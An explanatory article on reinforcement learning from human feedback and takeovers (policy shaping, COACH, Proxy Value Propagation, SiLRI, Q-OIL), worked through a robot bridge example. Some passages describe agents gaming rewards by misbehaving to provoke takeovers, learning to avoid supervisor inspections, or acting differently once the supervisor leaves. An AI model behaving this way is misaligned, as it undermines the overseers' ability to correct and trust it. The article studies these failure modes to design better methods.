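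These rewards can't make the robot prefer a worse route in the long run, but they can affect what it tries first. On a snowy morning, the detour is the best route, and the early gain of 10 points can lead the robot to learn this before it gets stuck on the bridge. If the warning was false, a robot that keeps exploring can still learn that the bridge is worth 96.

A person who praises and scolds the agent is unlikely to produce rewards of this form. In experiments in *Policy Shaping* (Griffith et al., 2013), an agent that treated feedback as reward could get stuck in endless loops when the feedback was rare or inconsistent. In a version of Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until a ghost approached.

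### Multiplying the policy by the feedback

Griffith and colleagues instead treat the labels "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. They assume each label is correct with probability C, which they call consistency.

Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is the best one, the probability of these labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

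P(action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w. Only the difference matters, so three "right" labels and one "wrong" have the same effect as two "right" labels alone.

The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own policy and rescales the products to add up to 1. At S, the robot's own Q-values are 96 for the bridge and 94 for the detour. If it chooses by softmax, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q / temperature). With a temperature of 2, the detour has a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27.

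Now the supervisor labels the detour "right" twice and the bridge "wrong" twice. With C = 0.8, the formula gives the detour a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 and the bridge 0.06. The products are 0.27 × 0.94 = 0.25 for the detour and 0.73 × 0.06 = 0.04 for the bridge, so the detour's probability rises to about 0.85. In the snow, this raises the average result from 65 points to 88.

This calculation considers each action's labels separately. Griffith and colleagues' full rule assumes that exactly one action is best, so a label against the bridge is also evidence for the detour:

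π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

Each of the four labels now favours the detour by 4 to 1, or 256 to 1 together, and the detour's probability rises to 0.99. Their agent also calculates its own probabilities differently, by keeping a range of plausible values for each action and estimating how often each action would be best.

### When the assumed consistency is wrong

The robot has to assume a value for C. The same four labels have very different effects depending on that value, using the simpler calculation:

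| Assumed C | Probability of the detour | Average result in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 55 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 65 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 68 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 94 |

At 0.5 the robot ignores the labels, and below 0.5 it does the opposite of what the supervisor wants. High values look best here only because all four labels are correct.

Overestimating C gives mistaken labels too much weight. If the supervisor wrongly recommends the snowy bridge with the same number of labels, the robot can correct the mistake because it will cross the bridge and learn from the results. Even with C = 0.95, its own experience outweighs the labels once it values the detour about 12 points above the bridge. A false warning about a dry bridge is harder to correct because the robot rarely crosses it to check.

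Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher who labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time. When the agent assumed C = 0.55, it learned only slightly faster than without feedback. Assuming C = 1 sped up learning in both of their games, but they warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping did much better than the three methods that turn labels into rewards or values. But in Pac-Man, when the teacher gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, a method that adds the feedback to the action values did better. In a larger version of the road-crossing game Frogger, only policy shaping improved on learning alone. The other methods need settings that depend on the size of the task, while policy shaping's setting, C, depends only on the teacher.

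*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) builds the multiplication into a neural network's policy. A simulated adviser could order an action by ruling out all the others. The advice changed the agent's behavior immediately and also affected what the network learned. In a maze of five rooms, 700 orders, each naming the right action, produced a slightly better policy than 10,000 punishments, each of which only ruled out one action.

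An early design, from *Introducing interactive help for reinforcement learners* (Montagne, Preux and Delepoulle, 2006), gives the agent two estimates of value, one from its own experience and one from the human's help. The agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the two, and the weight of the help gradually falls to zero. It updates only its own estimate, so rough or mistaken help can influence what it tries without permanently distorting its values.

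### Feedback changes as the agent improves

A single value of C also assumes that people judge an action the same way throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that their judgements change. Participants tried to train a virtual dog whose behaviour was fixed in advance. Some dogs behaved badly in the earlier rounds, some moderately well and some perfectly, but all took the same mediocre route in the last round.

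On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the mediocre route an average of +10 if the dog had been bad before, −18 if it had been moderately good, and −11 if it had been perfect. People seem to have judged whether the dog was improving, not just whether the step was correct.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. In the snow, a robot that takes the detour 27% of the time averages 65 points, so the detour has an advantage of 29. Once the robot always takes the detour, the advantage is zero, so praise can stop because the robot has learned what it was being taught.

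The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, and does nothing without feedback. One of its developers used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The developers had designed the visual features by hand and the robot had only five possible actions, which made learning much easier than starting from raw images.

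### Giving takeovers a value

A takeover gives the agent more information than a label because the person also demonstrates what to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes between learning from the intervention itself, which suggests that the agent's earlier behaviour was poor, and learning from the corrected actions. Proxy Value Propagation, which Peng, Mo and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023), uses both signals and needs no reward function.

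During a takeover, the software records the person's action and the one the agent would have taken. It trains the agent's Q-network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the overridden action −1. For all recorded steps, including those without a takeover, it also applies the Bellman equation with the reward left out:

Q(s, a) ← γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of one step towards the value of the next. Suppose the robot tries to enter the bridge and the person steers it onto the detour instead. At S, the detour now has a value of 1 and the bridge −1. With γ = 0.99, the move into S gets a value of 0.99, and the first move from the depot, three cells before S, gets 0.97. The robot therefore learns to head for S from places where nobody has taken over.

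A method can't simply give a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the agent's, because a reward has to be paired with the state that follows, and nobody knows where the overridden action would have led. That leaves only the +1 rewards, and the agent can collect more of them by misbehaving so that the person keeps taking over. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent failed to learn the task however much people helped.

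They tested the full method on a simulated driving task with traffic and obstacles. People used a keyboard to take over during training, and the agent then drove alone on new roads:

| Method | Steps under human control | Total training steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| The same method without temporal-difference learning | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
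| Intervention Weighted Regression (imitation) | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger (imitation) | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| Soft actor-critic (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 82% |

Spreading the values clearly matters, since success fell from 86% to 22% without it. Human help also made training much safer, with about 77 crashes compared with about 2,800 for soft actor-critic. The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested several versions saved during each run and reported the best one.

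In a version of the task with a gamepad, training took about an hour. At about 10 steps per second, 14,600 steps would be about 24 minutes of driving, but the person has to watch for the whole hour. In CARLA, another driving simulator, training took 30 minutes, and the agent then succeeded 73% of the time. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes.

### Training mobile robots in 15 minutes

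In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted the method to real robots. They added a term that makes the policy imitate the person's actions directly. Each robot started with an untrained network and made 2,000 decisions, five per second, which took about seven minutes of human supervision. Training finished within 15 minutes, including computing time and hardware delays.

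A delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images. The researchers compared it with a policy that only imitated about 2,000 recorded steps of human driving:

| Corridor test | Trained with takeovers | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 100% | 25% |
| Pass a fixed obstacle | 85% | 50% |
| Pass a moving person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 100% | 60% |

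The delivery robot and a four-legged robot also learned to follow a person, using the person's position in the camera image. The delivery robot succeeded in 80–100% of trials, depending on how the person moved, and the four-legged robot succeeded in all of its trials. The successes included sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated during training, where imitation alone failed every time.

Takeovers have an advantage over recorded driving because they happen where the robot makes mistakes. A person driving well down a corridor rarely ends up facing a wall, so recordings contain few examples of how to turn away from one. When a learning robot ends up facing a wall, the person can take over and show it what to do.

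Each result comes from 20 trials. If the robot passes a single obstacle 85% of the time and each attempt is independent, it would pass three in a row only 61% of the time. The training times apply to small networks that output only a forward speed and a turning speed.

### Silence is weak evidence of approval

Peng and colleagues treat a step without a takeover as consistent with what the person wants. But the person may not have noticed the problem, may be waiting to see if the robot recovers, or may react too late.

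In a made-up example, 20% of a robot's steps are bad, and a person takes over on 30% of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones. A takeover then raises the chance that a step was bad from 20% to 60%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 16%.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each state and action was. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were hardly worse than at other times, but it had stopped making progress over the previous several steps.

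A learner that attributes a takeover to the last action can therefore pick the wrong action. Suppose the person lets the robot step onto the snowy bridge, takes over only when it stops there, backs it off the bridge and returns control at S. Under Proxy Value Propagation, backing off the bridge has a value of 1, so stepping onto it gets 0.99. The detour has no label because nobody has demonstrated it. A robot that maximises these values will step onto the bridge again, because that leads to the higher-valued action of backing off.

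*MILE* models when and why people intervene, so that it can also learn from the times when they don't. According to the paper, earlier methods used periods without takeovers but didn't model why the person had stayed out. Such a model can allow for a supervisor who tolerates small mistakes, but it will draw the wrong conclusions from one who intervenes for reasons other than those it assumes.

Avoiding takeovers is also only a partial description of the task. A supervisor may accept either of two routes without intervening, even though one takes twice as long. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) proposes using the robot's earlier policy as a second source of information about the task, so that training changes the behavior that caused takeovers but favors keeping the rest. The experiments didn't involve human supervisors.

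### Which action the learner uses for its update

A learner also has to account for an override in its value estimates. Langlois and Everitt compare algorithms that all record the action that was actually carried out, but differ in how they value the next state. Each moves Q(s, a) towards

R + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the next action. The choice of a′ determines whether the agent's values include future overrides:

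| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Effect of later overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest Q-value | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the agent's own policy would choose | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action actually carried out, after any override | Includes them |

Plisnier and colleagues give an example of a bad order. In one state, an agent can earn 10 points or lose 10, but a person always forces it to take the losing action. Q-learning still assigns a value of 10 to moving into this state, because the better action would earn 10. Empirical Sarsa assigns a value of −10, so the agent learns to avoid the state, which is the better response if the order will never change.

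The same tendency can be harmful when the override is useful. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot at S for a ten-step inspection, and another path, worth 90 points, avoids S. From the cell before S, the route through S is worth 95 points without the stop and 85 with it. Q-learning learns the first value and keeps using the route, while Empirical Sarsa learns the second and avoids the inspection. If the inspections happen only during training, the robot trained with Empirical Sarsa will have learned a worse route.

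Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach the optimal values for the task without overrides, provided the agent keeps experiencing every action in every state. But a supervisor who redirects the robot before every snowy crossing keeps it from ever experiencing one. A Q-learner that started with a value of 96 for the bridge would still have that value and would cross as soon as the supervisor left. The penalty in action pruning and the −1 in Proxy Value Propagation are useful because they mark an action as a mistake without the robot having to make it.

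A designer can also record the action the agent proposed instead of the one carried out. The agent then learns as if the override were part of the environment. If the robot proposes the bridge and the supervisor sends it along the detour, the robot learns that choosing the bridge is worth 94 points. This is correct while the supervisor is there, but the same choice is worth 54 points once the supervisor leaves. The method is sensible only if the override will still be in place when the robot is working.

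### Learning from people who make mistakes

Proxy Value Propagation assumes that the person's action is always right, and Peng and colleagues found that poor human driving harms learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were on average worse than both their planned demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained policy. Sometimes the person and the robot also solved the task differently, with one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right. Training the robot to copy such corrections can leave it switching between the two approaches.

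Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use the person's consistency to decide how closely to imitate them. When their operators picked up a decorative knot to hang it on a hook, they moved in much the same way each time. Their movements varied much more where the task required precision. The method, SiLRI, fits an average human action and a spread, σ, for each state, and requires the robot's action to satisfy

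distance from the average human action ≤ κσ

where κ is a constant. If the robot moves outside this range, a penalty for that state grows until it returns. Where people are consistent, the robot has to stay close to what they do. Where they vary, it can rely more on its own estimates of value.

Operators can be consistent and still be wrong, though. If they all believe that a dry bridge is dangerous, they will all take the detour, and the robot will have to follow them. If half of them pass a post on the left and half on the right, the average steers into the post, as it does in blending, but the large spread lets the robot ignore it.

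On real robot arms, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time of HIL-SERL, a leading earlier method that mixes takeovers with the robot's own experience. Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI was 18 minutes faster, which implies that it took at most 18 minutes and HIL-SERL at most 36. SiLRI also reached a 100% success rate on longer tasks where other reinforcement-learning methods performed poorly.

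Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus, b, to every step taken by the human, while the task reward stays the same. To stop the bonus from rewarding the mistake that led to the takeover, it trains two value estimates, or critics:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_optimistic(s, a) ← r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The robot uses the optimistic critic to improve its policy. But both critics value the next state using only the task reward, so the bonus never spreads to earlier steps.

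In the bridge example, suppose the person again backs the robot off the bridge, and b is 5. The round trip from S to the bridge and back loses 2 points. With a single critic, the bonus of 5 would give the robot a net gain of 3 points per rescue, so it would keep returning to the bridge. With two critics, stepping onto the bridge is worth 92 and the detour 94, so the robot takes the detour. If it does end up on the bridge, backing off is worth 98 with the bonus, compared with 55 for crossing alone.

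The bonus has less effect as takeovers become rarer, because they make up a smaller share of the stored experience. The policy also has a separate term that gently encourages it to imitate corrections. Q-OIL achieved 10–50% higher success than competing methods in simulation and on real robots. It also improved pretrained vision-language-action policies on two tasks that require two arms, so this kind of training isn't limited to small networks trained from scratch.

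The same study suggests that some earlier results with simulated humans may not carry over to real ones. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with a simulated person who intervened when progress stalled as they did with real people. The ranking matched less well when the simulated person reacted to each bad action. In their simulation tests, Peng and colleagues used a simulated driver who took over when the agent's action looked unlikely, which is closer to the second, less realistic model. Their robot tests used real people, so they don't have this problem.

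### How much training is still necessary

These methods still need the robot to practise the task, and a person to watch it:

| Training | Starting point | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, mobile robots | Untrained network | 2,000 steps, within 15 minutes |
| Zhao and colleagues, robot arms | A small set of demonstrations | At most about 18 minutes to reach 90% success |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, simulated arm in the study of takeovers | Learning during supervision | About 8,000 steps per run, a fifth of them by the human |

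The third row describes the data used to study people's behaviour, not Q-OIL's training time. The times in the table also leave out some human work. For SiLRI, someone has to record the first demonstrations, and the robot needs a signal that marks success. Zhao and colleagues used small networks partly because training large vision-language-action models during a task takes so much computing power.

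If a robot already works well except in snow and will encounter snow often, 15 minutes of practice may be worthwhile. But the practice has to include snowy crossings, or at least takeovers just before them. None of these experiments measured whether learning from takeovers in one situation made a robot worse at others it had already mastered.
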